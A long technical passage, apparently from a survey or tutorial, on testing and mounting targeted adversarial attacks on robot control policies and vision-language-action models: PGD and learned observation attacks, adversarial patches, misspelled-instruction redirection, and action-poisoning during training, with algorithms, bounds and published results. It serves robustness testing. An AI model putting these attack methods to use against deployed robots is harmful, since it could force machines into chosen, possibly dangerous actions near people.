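A test that uses only boundary targets overstates how well an adversary can choose actions in general. Such tests are common. Ma and colleagues used only boundary targets in their single-agent tasks with continuous actions, and added the target "remain in place" only in their two multi-agent tasks. Rathbun and colleagues also used only extreme targets for their two robots and Half Cheetah. These results are good evidence about extreme commands, which may be the most dangerous ones, but they do not show that an adversary could force a specific intermediate action, such as steering a car 7° to the left.

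A fairer test would include:

- **Both uniform extremes**, all 1 and all −1.
- **A mixed extreme**, such as (1, −1) for the two-wheeled robot. None of Dai and colleagues' six targets was of this type, and an attack that simply drives every output upwards would fail on it.
- **The centre**, all zeros, with its clean hit rate beside it, because some agents spend much of their time there.
- **Random interior targets**, drawn uniformly from the actions that are more than τ from every limit. The tester should draw them before seeing any results.
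- **A partly extreme target**, such as (1, 0.2), in which one component can overshoot and the other cannot.
- **The target that would do the most harm** on the machine in question, wherever it lies.

The tester should check that every target is within the allowed range and, on a real machine, within what the actuators can deliver.

Even if an attack succeeds on all of 10 random interior targets, the tester can be 95% confident only that it would succeed on at least 74% of such targets. With 30 successes out of 30, this lower bound rises to 90%. These bounds require the tester to decide in advance what counts as success on one target, such as a hit rate of at least 90%.

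Results should be reported separately for each target, along with the clean agent's hit rate on that target. An attack that always hits two extreme targets and never hits two interior ones has the same 50% average as an attack that hits all four half the time, so the average doesn't show how success varies by target.

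## Testing a trained controller while it runs

Once the targets are fixed, the most direct test is to attack the trained controller while it runs. Its parameters no longer change, so the adversary has two points of attack, the observation the policy receives and the command it outputs.

### Computing a disturbance for one step

Suppose the robot's observation is a list of numbers s, and the adversary can change each number by at most ε, called the budget. The adversary looks for a false observation ŝ that solves

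minimise d(π(ŝ), a†) subject to |ŝⱼ − sⱼ| ≤ ε for every input j.

The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the true observation, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the policy on ŝ and measure the distance between its output and a†.
3. Compute the slope of that distance with respect to each input, by working backwards through the network.
4. Move each input a small step in the direction that reduces the distance.
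5. Project back into the budget: if an input is now more than ε from its true value, return it to the nearest permitted value. Do the same for values the sensor could never produce.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, perhaps 20 times, and keep the best ŝ.

The adversary repeats this search at every step. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, call this attack targeted PGD. In their version, the adversary tries to push the controller toward the action a target policy would take in the current state. A fixed a† is the special case in which the target policy takes a† in every state.

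An adversary that can push each component of an action to its target separately may still be unable to reach all the targets at once, even with a perfect optimiser. Suppose the two-wheeled robot has two inputs and currently outputs (0.5, 0.5). Raising the first input by one unit raises the left wheel's command by 2 and lowers the right wheel's by 1. Raising the second raises the left by 1 and the right by 2. With a budget of 0.1 per input, the adversary can add up to 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 to either wheel, so it can bring either one to 0.8, but it can't produce (0.8, 0.8). The disturbance that brings the left wheel to 0.8 brings the right wheel only to 0.6, and the one that brings the right wheel to 0.8 lowers the left to 0.4.

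The optimiser can also fail to find a solution that exists. If the actor ends in tanh and its output before tanh is 5, the slope of tanh there is about 0.0002. Once the output rounds to 1, the computed slope can be exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction. Measuring the distance before tanh avoids this. A boundary target would be infinite before tanh, so the tester can aim at a large finite value instead.

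### Why a large deviation is not control

Many published attacks use the same methods for a different purpose. The maximal action difference attack (MAD) looks for the permitted observation that moves the policy's output furthest from its normal value, in any direction. Others, including the attack in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), minimise the agent's total reward.

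Such an attack can move the agent's action away from the target. Suppose the robot normally outputs (0.5, 0.5) and the target is (0.5, −0.5). If MAD drives the output to (−1, −1), each wheel's command changes by 1.5, and the largest component error relative to the target grows from 1 to 1.5.

In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of attack on simulated robots that learned to move from camera images. On Walker Run, a running task for a two-legged robot, PGD cut the average return by 84%, from 718 to 118. When they aimed PGD at a range of values for one joint, it succeeded only 58% of the time, a rate that could not be inferred from the loss of return.

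Minimising a controller's reward doesn't necessarily make it do the opposite of its task. Yamabe and colleagues attacked simulated robot arms that had learned tasks such as closing a window, to try to make them open it instead. The reward for opening the window is not simply the negative of the reward for closing it, so an arm that earns as little as possible on its own task may just wave about.

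### Steering one component from camera images

SEBA, Huang and colleagues' own attack, is black-box. The adversary can see the agent's actions and rewards but has no access to its network. The adversary can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

A generator network produces the disturbance for each image. The adversary can't compute gradients through the victim, so it trains a second network, the shadow critic, to predict the victim's total reward on disturbed images. It trains the generator with the critic's gradients instead. A third network penalises disturbances that make the image look unnatural, and a learned simulator provides extra training data. In the reward-lowering version, training took 160,000 environment steps and 800,000 queries to the victim. Once trained, the generator doesn't need to query the victim again.

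For the targeted version, Huang and colleagues changed the generator's objective so that one chosen action component would fall in an interval 0.2 wide. The two comparison attacks, PGD and one that follows a critic's gradient, had white-box access. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | Component | Target interval | PGD | Critic-based | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 4th of 6 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 60.8% | 68.1% | 96.6% |
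| Walker Walk | 5th of 6 | −0.6 to −0.4 | 37.2% | 53.2% | 91.3% |
| Walker Run | 2nd of 6 | −0.7 to −0.5 | 58.0% | 64.5% | 95.6% |
| Reacher Hard | 2nd of 2 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 46.2% | 57.4% | 93.2% |
| Hopper Stand | 3rd of 4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 76.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% |

These are good results for interior values, which the adversary can't reach just by pushing an output to its limit. Each interval extends 0.1 either side of its midpoint, so a uniformly random command would land in it 10% of the time. A trained agent may do so far more often, even without an attack. A robot standing still could hold one joint near a constant torque, so some of the 98.8% on Hopper Stand may be normal behaviour. Huang and colleagues don't report the hit rate for unattacked agents, which would show how much.

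The other components could take any value. If SEBA could steer each of Walker Walk's six components with 91.3% probability, and its failures were independent, it would steer all six on 58% of steps. As the two-wheel example shows, the true figure could also be zero.

### Steering a whole behaviour

An adversary who wants a controller to close a window may not be able to write down the sequence of different actions this takes. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) learns the target behaviour from comparisons. A judge sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the one closer to what the adversary wants. *RAT* learns a reward function from these choices and uses it to train an "intention policy" that behaves as the adversary would like.

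At the same time, RAT trains an adversary network that disturbs the victim's observations by a limited amount. The network learns to make the victim's action distribution match the intention policy's in the same state. Another component gives more weight to the states that most affect the outcome. In the experiments, a script with access to the right answers replaced the human judge and supplied 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons per task.

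The main victims were simulated robot arms trained with soft actor-critic. In eight tests, the adversary tried to make the arm move an object to a place it chose. In the other eight, it tried to make the arm do the opposite of its learned task. RAT succeeded in 72.5% to 99.0% of episodes, while random disturbances succeeded in at most 5.5%. Results varied widely on some tasks, including a window task where success averaged 72.5% with a standard deviation of 40 points.

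The intention policy contributed most of this. When Bai and colleagues removed it, the success rate fell from 99.1% to 21.7% on one drawer task and from 84.4% to zero on one faucet task.

RAT's success rates measure outcomes, so they don't show how often the victim's action was close to the intention policy's. In the first eight tests, the object had to end up within 5 centimetres of the adversary's goal, which many different action sequences could achieve. Bai and colleagues also prove that the slope of the adversary's training loss approaches zero. This means that training settles down, but the victim's actions may still be some distance from the intended ones.

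Bai and colleagues also attacked Decision Transformers, which are trained on recorded actions, a method closer to imitation than to trial and error. Under attack, a simulated cheetah ran backwards and a walker balanced on one foot. They show these behaviours in pictures but give no success rates for them.

### When step-by-step attacks fail and learned ones succeed

Yamabe and colleagues point out that RAT needs white-box access to the victim. Their Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA) avoids this requirement by treating the victim as part of the environment. The adversary's action is the false observation it sends, and the victim's response counts as part of the environment's next step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the adversary without gradients from the victim's network.

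The adversary's reward is based on 20 recorded episodes of the desired task. A second network learns to distinguish the attacked victim's behaviour from these demonstrations, and the adversary gets a higher reward when the network can't distinguish them. Four episodes worked almost as well as 20. In an even more restricted "no-box" version, the adversary has access to the victim's observations but not its actions.

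Yamabe and colleagues compared BIA with targeted PGD, random disturbances and SA-RL, which trains an adversary directly on the reward for the target task. They attacked robot arms trained with PPO and changed each input by at most 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives the share of 50 episodes in which the arm completed the adversary's task.

| Adversary's task | Random | Targeted PGD | SA-RL | BIA |
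|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 0% | 8% | 100% | 72% |
| Open window | 0% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Close drawer | 22% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Close faucet | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| Open faucet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Press handle | 2% | 16% | 98% | 100% |
| Pull handle | 0% | 6% | 92% | 100% |
| Lock door | 0% | 4% | 46% | 50% |
| Unlock door | 0% | 0% | 68% | 64% |

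Targeted PGD averaged 11%, while BIA and SA-RL both averaged 58%. PGD had full access to the victim's network and the target policy, so lack of information does not explain the gap. Yamabe and colleagues attribute it to PGD treating each step in isolation. They found that in many states the victim's action was still far from the target policy's after PGD had finished. A learned adversary can accept a less exact match at one step to lead the arm into a state where the next steps are easier.

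A tester who had used only PGD would have seen the handle-pulling attack fail in 94% of episodes, although BIA succeeded in all of them.

This comparison scores completed tasks, so it is limited evidence about attacks that aim for a single action. PGD might still do well when the adversary needs one particular command at one particular moment. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that the hardest tasks, such as opening the drawer, are those in which the target behaviour differs most from the victim's own. However, zero successes in 50 episodes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6% for that attack, and untested attacks might succeed more often.

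### Models that turn images and instructions into actions

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot actions. The two models in the main 2026 case, OpenVLA and π₀-FAST, learned by imitating recorded robot demonstrations. They have no reward function or critic for an adversary to exploit, but an observation attack needs only the trained model's mapping from inputs to actions.

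Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, attacked both models with a patch, a small picture in the camera's view. The adversary can put anything in the patch but can't alter the rest of the image, the instruction or the model, so the constraint is on area instead of the change per pixel. Their method, DURA, optimises one patch over many camera frames and instructions so that it keeps working as the scene changes.

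To make the patch look ordinary, DURA starts from a natural image, adds noise to it, and removes the noise with a pretrained image generator. After each denoising step, it adjusts the image slightly to bring the robot's output closer to the target action, such as staying still or moving forward. With white-box access, DURA computes the adjustment from the model's gradients. Without it, DURA estimates the adjustment from the model's output actions on 2,048 random variations per update, or 204,800 queries per patch at 100 updates.

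Han and colleagues' main metric, the attack success rate, is the share of episodes in which the robot failed its task. It doesn't measure whether the robot took the target action. For OpenVLA in simulation, the rate was 100% with white-box access and 86.0% with black-box access, but the robot also failed in 23.5% of episodes with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one.

A second measure, "attack precision", does address that. It is the share of steps that match the target action, averaged over episodes:

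| Condition | Average | Range across four task suites |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.0% | 19–32% |
| DURA, black-box | 67.3% | 48–84% |
| DURA, white-box | 82.0% | 61–99% |

The patch therefore raised the match rate by 42 to 57 percentage points. This is substantial control over one action, but much less than a headline figure of 100% might suggest. The figures are harder to interpret because Han and colleagues don't give a numerical tolerance for a match and have no match rate for the harmless patch. The harmless patch by itself raised task failures by 16 points, and it might also have made the robot hesitate more often.

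Unlike the controllers above, OpenVLA divides each action component into bins and chooses one. Its output can match an adversary's target exactly if the target is one of the available values. Otherwise, the closest it can get is the nearest available value.

Han and colleagues also printed a patch and showed it to a real robot arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch was in view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. They report no success rate for the real arm.

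An adversary can also alter the robot's instruction. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) made small changes to instructions, such as misspelling "stove" as "staove" in "put the bowl on the stove". The changed text could not mention the adversary's goal. An attack counted as a success only if the robot failed the original task and completed a different one chosen in advance, such as putting the bowl on the plate. The success rate exceeded 90% on seven of the nine model designs they tested.

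They argue that forcing one action, or even sustaining it, is different from controlling what the robot accomplishes. Moving a bowl requires reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing, and each action changes the camera's next image. They ran candidate instructions on the robot and scored them on the observations that followed, because recordings of normal behaviour would not have shown the scenes those instructions produce.

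Their analysis also shows how action errors add up. Let eₖ be the distance at step k between the attacked robot's action and the action of a reference controller that reaches the adversary's goal, measured in the state the attacked robot is actually in. After K steps, the two final states differ by at most

L × (αᴷ⁻¹e₀ + αᴷ⁻²e₁ + … + eₖ₋₁), where the last term is the error at step K − 1.

Here L is the most that one unit of action error can shift the next state, and α is the largest factor by which an existing gap between states can grow in one step. Suppose L is 5 centimetres for the two-wheeled robot and every action is within 0.05 of the reference. After 20 steps, the robot is at most 5 centimetres off if α is 1, and at most 14 centimetres off if α is 1.1. When α is above 1, early errors can add more to the final gap than late ones. The bound requires the action error to be at most e at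 every step, so a 95% hit rate is not enough to apply it with e = τ.

### Altering the command

An adversary who can overwrite the command does not need this optimisation. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a grid-world example in which an adversary that alters observations has to trick the agent into entering lava, while one that alters actions can force it in. A tester who gives the adversary full control of the command will measure a 100% success rate for any target the machine accepts, so the test will reveal nothing about the policy.

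The test becomes informative when the adversary can change the command only slightly. If it can shift the agent's action a by at most ε, it can hit the target set only when

d(a, a†) ≤ ε + τ.

With ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, an adversary can't turn (0.5, 0.5) into the target (0.5, −0.5), because the right wheel's command is 1 away from its target and ε + τ is only 0.25. The tester can count how often a hit is possible without running an attack, using a log of the agent's ordinary commands. If 3% of them lie within ε + τ of the target, the adversary can hit it on about 3% of steps without first steering the robot into a different situation.

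In an action attack, the budget directly limits how far a command can move, so a change of 0.2 moves the command by at most 0.2. In an observation attack, the policy can amplify the change, as in the earlier example, where a budget of 0.1 moved a wheel's command by 0.3.

To achieve more, the adversary has to steer over many steps, and getting as close as possible to a† may not be the best way to do that. From (0.5, 0.5), one of the closest permitted commands to (0.5, −0.5) is (0.5, 0.3), which turns the robot by about 23° in a second. The command (0.7, 0.3) is no closer, but it turns the robot by 46°. The policy observes the true heading and steers back, so the adversary has to plan for these corrections too.

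Two earlier works address this planning problem. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of distributing a perturbation budget. The "myopic" attack has a separate budget for each step and divides it among the action components. The "look-ahead" attack has one budget for a window of several steps and uses a model of the agent's dynamics to choose when to apply it. With the same total budget, the look-ahead attack did more damage. Both attacks minimise reward, so neither aims at a target action, but a pooled budget would still help an adversary who has one. In the example, a budget of 0.2 per step never reverses the right wheel, but pooling it over five steps gives 1.0, which is enough to reach (0.5, −0.5) once.

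*Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) replaces the explicit optimisation with a second reinforcement learning agent. This adversary learns by trial and error to disturb the victim's commands so that the system reaches the adversary's own goal state. It needs a working copy of the victim and its environment, or a close substitute, to practise on. Success shows that small command changes can together bring the system to a chosen state, but not which actions occurred on the way.

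### Running the test

The tester should freeze the policy, use the same noise setting as in deployment, and log the true observation, the disturbed observation and the command at every step. Each target needs at least three runs from the same starting states: one with no attack, one with the optimised attack, and one with random disturbances of the same size. A patch attack also needs a run with a harmless patch.

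Random disturbances are a weak test of a controller, especially one that sees images, because their effects mostly cancel out, while an optimised attack changes every input in the direction that helps the attacker. Huang and colleagues' images each contain 21,168 numbers (84 × 84 pixels in three colours). If a policy responds equally strongly to all of them, randomly adding or subtracting ε typically moves a component of the action √21,168, or about 145, times less than the best disturbance does. A run with random disturbances shows whether noise alone explains an attack's success, but surviving it is little evidence of robustness.

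The next runs should vary the budget and include a learned adversary as well as PGD. Learned adversaries take longer to prepare but act faster. Yamabe and colleagues needed about six hours to train BIA, which then produced each false observation in a single pass through a network. Targeted PGD needed no training but took 37 seconds of computation per episode. A tester can pause a simulator while a slow attack computes, which shows what is possible in principle but not whether an adversary could do it in real time.

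If the attack fails, the tester still has to find out whether the policy resisted it or the optimiser was too weak. Several signs point to the optimiser:

- An adversary with less access does better. A white-box adversary could run any black-box attack, so SEBA's 91.3% on Walker Walk shows that PGD's 37.2% was far from the limit.
- Success keeps rising with more iterations or more random starting points.
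- Success falls when the budget grows. The larger budget permits everything that the smaller one did, so the best possible attack can't get worse.
- The slopes are zero or nearly so, because of a saturated output or because a processing step rounds the observation.
- A different attack works on the same policy. On a small maze task with camera images and discrete actions, BIA raised the average reward that the adversary wanted from 0.37 to only 0.48. A white-box learned attack, PA-AD, raised it to 0.92.

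A planted solution tests the optimiser more directly. The tester picks a disturbance that uses the full budget, records the action the policy outputs, and gives the optimiser that action as its target without revealing the disturbance. The target can therefore be reached exactly within the budget. If the optimiser regularly misses it by more than τ, its failures on other targets are not evidence of robustness. The planted action should be well away from the agent's normal one, or the undisturbed observation will already produce an action close enough to count as a success.

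Passing this check makes a failed attack stronger evidence that no attack would succeed, but the actual target may still be harder to find than the planted one. Only a proof that covers every disturbance within the budget can rule out a successful attack. Without one, the tester can report the smallest distance to a† that any attack achieved at each budget, along with the attacks used and their computing time.

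## Replacing actions during training to teach a target policy

An adversary that overwrites an agent's actions during training can teach the agent to choose the target action itself. The adversary then needs no access to the deployed machine, whereas one that attacks a finished controller has to keep overwriting its commands.

### How replacement changes what the agent learns

The adversary lets the agent's action through if it lies in the target set, and otherwise replaces it with a bad action. The agent doesn't observe the substitution, so it attributes each result to the action it chose. It gradually learns that only actions in the target set yield good rewards.

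Suppose the adversary wants the two-wheeled robot to turn on the spot, with target action (0.5, −0.5), instead of driving to its dock. Whenever the robot outputs a command outside the target set, the adversary sends full reverse to the motors. If the robot outputs (0.8, 0.8), it rolls backwards and loses reward. Turning on the spot is better because the robot stays where it is.

Replacing every other action with the target action would not help the attacker. Every command would then make the robot turn on the spot, so training would not favor (0.5, −0.5) over (0.8, 0.8).

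*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) introduced this kind of attack for stochastic bandits, a simpler learning problem with no states. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward with a fixed average. Whenever the agent picks a non-target arm, an adversary that knows the averages replaces it with the worst arm. An adversary that doesn't know the averages can estimate them from the rewards it sees and substitute the arm with the lowest lower confidence bound, which is the estimated average minus a margin for uncertainty. Rarely tried arms have wide margins, so the adversary tries them first and settles on the worst arm as the margins shrink. Against UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, the number of replacements grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

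Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, extended the attack to tasks with finitely many states and actions. When the agent deviates from the target policy, the adversary executes the worst action with probability α and the target action otherwise. The worst action is the one with the lowest Q-value if the agent follows the target policy afterwards. Writing V† and Q† for the values under the target policy, a deviation in state s appears to the agent to be worth

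V†(s) − α × (V†(s) − minₐ Q†(s, a)).

Setting α to 1 gives the strongest attack, and setting it to 0 gives the useless one described above. The difference in brackets is the gap between the target action and the worst action, and Δ_min is the smallest such gap over all states and steps.

Because of the gap, the agent loses at least αΔ_min of reward each time it deviates from the target policy, which is the best policy in the falsified task. An agent with total regret R therefore deviates at most R / (αΔ_min) times on average, and the adversary replaces no more actions than that.

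Suppose one step of full reverse lowers the robot's reward by 0.05 in that step and in every later one. With ten steps left, the gap between turning on the spot and reversing once is 0.5. On the last step the gap is 0.05, so Δ_min is at most 0.05. If Δ_min is 0.05, α is 1 and the regret is 1,000, then the agent deviates at most 20,000 times on average, which is 2% of a million training steps.

### Targets that replacement cannot teach cheaply

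Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that replacing actions alone cannot guarantee success when rewards are bounded. The theorem applies to adversaries that replace an action only when the agent deviates from the target policy. An adversary that also replaced actions that followed the target policy would have to keep intervening after the agent had learned it, so the number of replacements would grow in proportion to the length of training.

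Their counterexample has two states, two actions and two steps. Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and gives a reward of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. Action 2 moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of 1. The target policy always takes action 1, so an agent that starts in state 1 and follows it receives a total reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

Suppose the agent chooses action 2 on the first step and action 1 on the second. If the adversary leaves action 2 unchanged, the agent earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. If it substitutes action 1, the agent earns 0.5. Neither choice makes the deviation earn less than the target policy, so the agent has no reason to prefer the target.

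This result doesn't contradict the guarantees of Liu and Lai or of Luo and colleagues, because both assume that the gap Δ_min is above zero. In the counterexample, the target action is the worst action in every state, so the gap is zero. A positive gap is also necessary for any attack that doesn't replace target actions. If the target action is the worst in some state, every substitute does at least as well, so the agent loses nothing by deviating there.

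The "worst" policy here is the one that earns the agent the least possible reward, such as backing away from the dock at full speed. An adversary can't use this method to teach the robot that policy. But if the reward function doesn't account for people, a command that drives the robot into someone may earn a middling reward, and the adversary may be able to teach the robot to choose that command.

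This limit disappears if the adversary also replaces target actions. In Liu and Lai's exchange attack, the adversary swaps the target action with the best action, so the agent gets the best results when it outputs the target. In Rangi and colleagues' example, swapping actions 1 and 2 throughout training makes action 1 the better choice in both states. However, once the agent has learned the target, the adversary has to intervene almost every time the agent acts.

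Liu and Lai list a second drawback of the exchange attack, which is that it doesn't lower the agent's reward. This is an advantage for an adversary whose target is the deployed machine, because the training curve looks normal. Suppose the adversary reverses the sign of both wheel speeds throughout training. The robot learns to drive forward by outputting (−1, −1), and when the adversary stops interfering, the same output drives it backwards. A tester can catch this by evaluating the trained policy in a copy of the environment without the adversary.

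An adversary that can also falsify rewards needs less manipulation. Whenever the learner deviates from the target policy, Rangi and colleagues' combined attack executes the target action instead and reports a reward of zero. In the counterexample, deviating on the first step then earns 0 + 0.25 instead of 0.5. The attack requires no knowledge of the environment and works for any target policy whose actions all have average rewards above zero. If the learner's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, the total manipulation does too.

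Falsifying rewards alone can also fail. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this in tasks where rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. The test finds the largest margin by which the target action can be made to beat every alternative by altering rewards, without changing the target action's own reward. An attack can succeed with little manipulation only if this margin is positive. In Rangi and colleagues' example, the margin is −0.1, because an agent that deviates still gets 0 + 0.6 when its reward for deviating is cut to zero, compared with 0.5 under the target policy.

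Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to learned linear approximations of three control tasks. The adversary achieved its goal in 97% to 100% of the cases that the test classed as vulnerable, and failed in 88% to 93% of those classed as robust. They compared policies by their network weights, so these results don't show how close the agent's actions came to the target actions.

### From a list of actions to a continuous range

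In Liu and Lai's black-box attack, LCB-H, the adversary estimates the Q-value of every action in every state. This requires observing what happens when a bad action is followed by the target policy. So when the agent deviates from the target policy, the adversary executes the target action most of the time, and with probability only 1/H, where H is the number of steps per episode, it executes the action that appears worst. Liu and Lai tested LCB-H for a billion episodes on each of several small grid worlds, one of which had ten positions and five moves. The number of replacements grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

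This attack's cost bound becomes infinite in a continuous range of actions because the adversary may have to try every action. An adversary can avoid this if nearby actions have similar effects, because one trial then gives information about a whole region. The simplest setting for this idea is X-armed bandits, whose arms form a continuous range. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Action-Manipulation Attack and Defense to X-Armed Bandits*, attacked a learner that organises the range of arms as a tree of regions. Their adversary uses a tree of lower bounds to replace the learner's choices, so that the learner keeps selecting regions that contain the target arm. The number of replacements grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Continuous control adds states and a sequence of steps to this problem.

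### The oracle attack on continuous actions

Luo and colleagues' white-box version, the oracle attack, leaves actions in the target set unchanged and replaces all others with the worst action. The agent therefore has an incentive to learn πᵒ, the policy that earns the most reward within that set. This policy might not choose the target action itself. Suppose the robot's target action is (0.5, −0.5), the target set contains actions within a Euclidean distance of 0.05, and creeping forward earns slightly more than staying put. The best action in the set may then be about (0.535, −0.465), at its edge.

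The gap now compares πᵒ with the worst action:

Δ_min = the smallest value of Vᵒ(s) − minₐ Qᵒ(s, a) over all states and steps,

where Vᵒ and Qᵒ are the values under πᵒ. Luo and colleagues point out that a larger tolerance may increase the gap, because it may admit better actions. Even a target action that is the worst available can have a positive gap if something better lies within the tolerance, although the gap would vanish at a tolerance of zero. In that case, the attack can meet its definition of success while giving the agent a reason to avoid a† itself.

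Luo and colleagues prove that πᵒ is the best policy in the falsified task by working backwards. On the last step, any action outside the target set earns what the worst action earns, which is less than πᵒ earns. One step earlier, the agent can expect πᵒ's value from then on, so the same comparison applies, and so on back to the first step. The regret argument then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

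number of replacements ≤ [R + 2H²√(R ln(1/δ))] / Δ_min.

With the robot's gap of 0.05, a regret of 1,000, ten steps per episode and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 239,000 replacements, 12 times the bound on the average. The difference comes from the second term in the numerator, which matters less as regret grows.

The bound guarantees a falling rate of replacement only if regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Luo and colleagues don't prove this for DDPG, PPO or TD3, the learners they attacked, and constant exploration noise can keep regret from growing that slowly. If an agent's action has one component and its mean is exactly on target, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 still takes it outside a tolerance of 0.0625 on 53% of steps, so the adversary has to keep replacing more than half of the agent's actions.

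If the target set is small, the agent may also rarely hit it at the start. Luo and colleagues therefore let the adversary wait for some episodes before intervening. During this time, actions near the target set give results similar to those inside it, which can help the agent find the set. Once the attack starts, results drop abruptly at the edge of the set. Each episode of waiting adds at most H misses to the bound on how often the agent misses the target set.

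### Searching for the worst action

Luo and colleagues' black-box attack, LCBT (lower confidence bound tree), has to find bad actions by trial. The adversary divides the state space into M cells and keeps a binary tree of action regions for each step of the episode. The root is the whole action range, and each split divides a region in two. For the slider, whose action runs from −1 to 1, the first two regions could be the negative and the positive actions. Each region has one representative action. The attack works as follows:

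1. If the agent's action is in the target set, the adversary lets it through.
2. Otherwise, it starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child region with the smaller lower bound, until it reaches a region it has not yet split.
3. It executes that region's representative action and records the rewards that follow.
4. At the end of the episode, it updates its value estimates and lower bounds.
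5. It splits a region once it has tried it often enough that the region's width is a larger source of uncertainty than the limited number of trials.

The lower bound for a region at depth D, after n trials in the current state cell, is

L = Q̂ − (H − h + 1)√(ln(C) / (2n)) − w − νρᴰ.

Here Q̂ is the estimated Q-value and h is the current step. C grows with the number of cells, episodes and regions. The second term accounts for having only n trials, and w accounts for differences between states in the same cell. The last term accounts for differences between actions in the same region, where ν is the size of the whole action range and ρ is the factor by which each split shrinks a region. A region's children give a second lower bound, and the adversary uses the higher of the two. New regions start with a bound of minus infinity, so the adversary tries them early.

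Luo and colleagues' proof treats the adversary's value estimate as unbiased, which is not generally true while the agent is still deviating from the target policy. After executing a bad action, the adversary counts the later rewards only if it makes no further replacement in that episode, and otherwise counts them as zero. Suppose the bad action earns 0.5 and the target policy would earn another 0.8 afterward. If the agent deviates later in half of the episodes, the average estimate is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 instead of 1.3. LCB-H avoids this problem by executing the target action on most deviations and weighting the results accordingly. Without a similar correction, the guarantee for the black-box attack is less certain than the one for the oracle attack.

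### What the search costs in high dimensions

Luo and colleagues' bound for LCBT has one term for the agent's regret and one for the search. The regret in this case is dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for each separate episode, because the adversary's choice of bad actions changes as it learns. The search term is

18MH² ln(2MHK²/δ₁) × N / (Δ_min − 2w)²,

where K is the number of episodes, N is the total number of tree nodes and δ₁ is the allowed probability of error in the value estimates. The number of nodes in each tree grows at most in proportion to Kᴱ, with

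E = ln 2 / ln(2/ρ²).

If the action has d components and the splits halve each side of the region in turn, it takes d splits to halve the region's width. Each split therefore shrinks the width by an average factor of ρ = 2^(−1/d), the value Luo and colleagues used in their experiments. Then 2/ρ² = 2^(1 + 2/d), and so

E = 1 / (1 + 2/d) = d / (d + 2).

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the search cost per episode falls as K^(−2/(d+2)). The table shows how much longer training must run to reduce this per-episode part of the bound tenfold.

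| Action components | E | Increase in episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 32 times |
| 2 | 1/2 | 100 times |
| 5 | 5/7 | about 3,200 times |
| 6 | 3/4 | 10,000 times |
| 17 | 17/19 | about 3 billion times |

E stays below 1 for any number of components, so in theory the amount of searching always grows more slowly than the length of training. For a robot with 17 joints, the difference would be too small to notice in any realistic training run.

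The bound can be uninformative even with one component. In the slider experiment, M was 16, H was 10 and K was 30,000. Every tree has at least three nodes, and the rewards on the last step limit Δ_min to at most 2. Even with these most favourable values and δ₁ = 0.05, the search term allows about 6 million replacements in a run of only 300,000 steps. The theorem therefore shows how the number of replacements grows in the long run, but gives no useful limit for that experiment.

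The number of state cells is another obstacle. Luo and colleagues used 81 cells for two state variables and 59,049 for five, or nine intervals per variable. At the same resolution, 17 state variables would need about 17 quadrillion cells.

These calculations limit what Luo and colleagues can guarantee, but an actual attack may take much less effort. The adversary needs only an action that is clearly worse than the target, not the worst possible one. For a walking robot, many random combinations of torques might be bad enough.

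### The experiments

Luo and colleagues ran their tests on three simulated tasks with ten steps per episode. The first is the slider described earlier, which earns a reward equal to the size of its action and gets −1 if it falls off its rail. In the second, a vehicle moves on a square plane by exactly the commanded amount and earns more the closer it is to the centre. The target policy for this task approaches the centre but stays at least 1 unit away. The third task is a five-dimensional version of the second.

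They tested each combination at two points in training, and the table gives the two hit rates as a range.

| Task and tolerance | Agent | Oracle attack | LCBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider, 0.0625 | DDPG | 99.8–99.9% | 99.1% |
| Slider, 0.0625 | PPO | 98.6% | 98.6–99.5% |
| Vehicle, 0.31 | DDPG | 77.5–83.6% | 70.7–72.7% |
| Vehicle, 0.31 | TD3 | 99.6–99.9% | 98.6–99.1% |
| Five-dimensional vehicle, 0.497 | DDPG | 82.5–88.1% | 52.8–64.6% |
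| Five-dimensional vehicle, 0.497 | TD3 | 95.9–98.3% | 97.0–97.4% |

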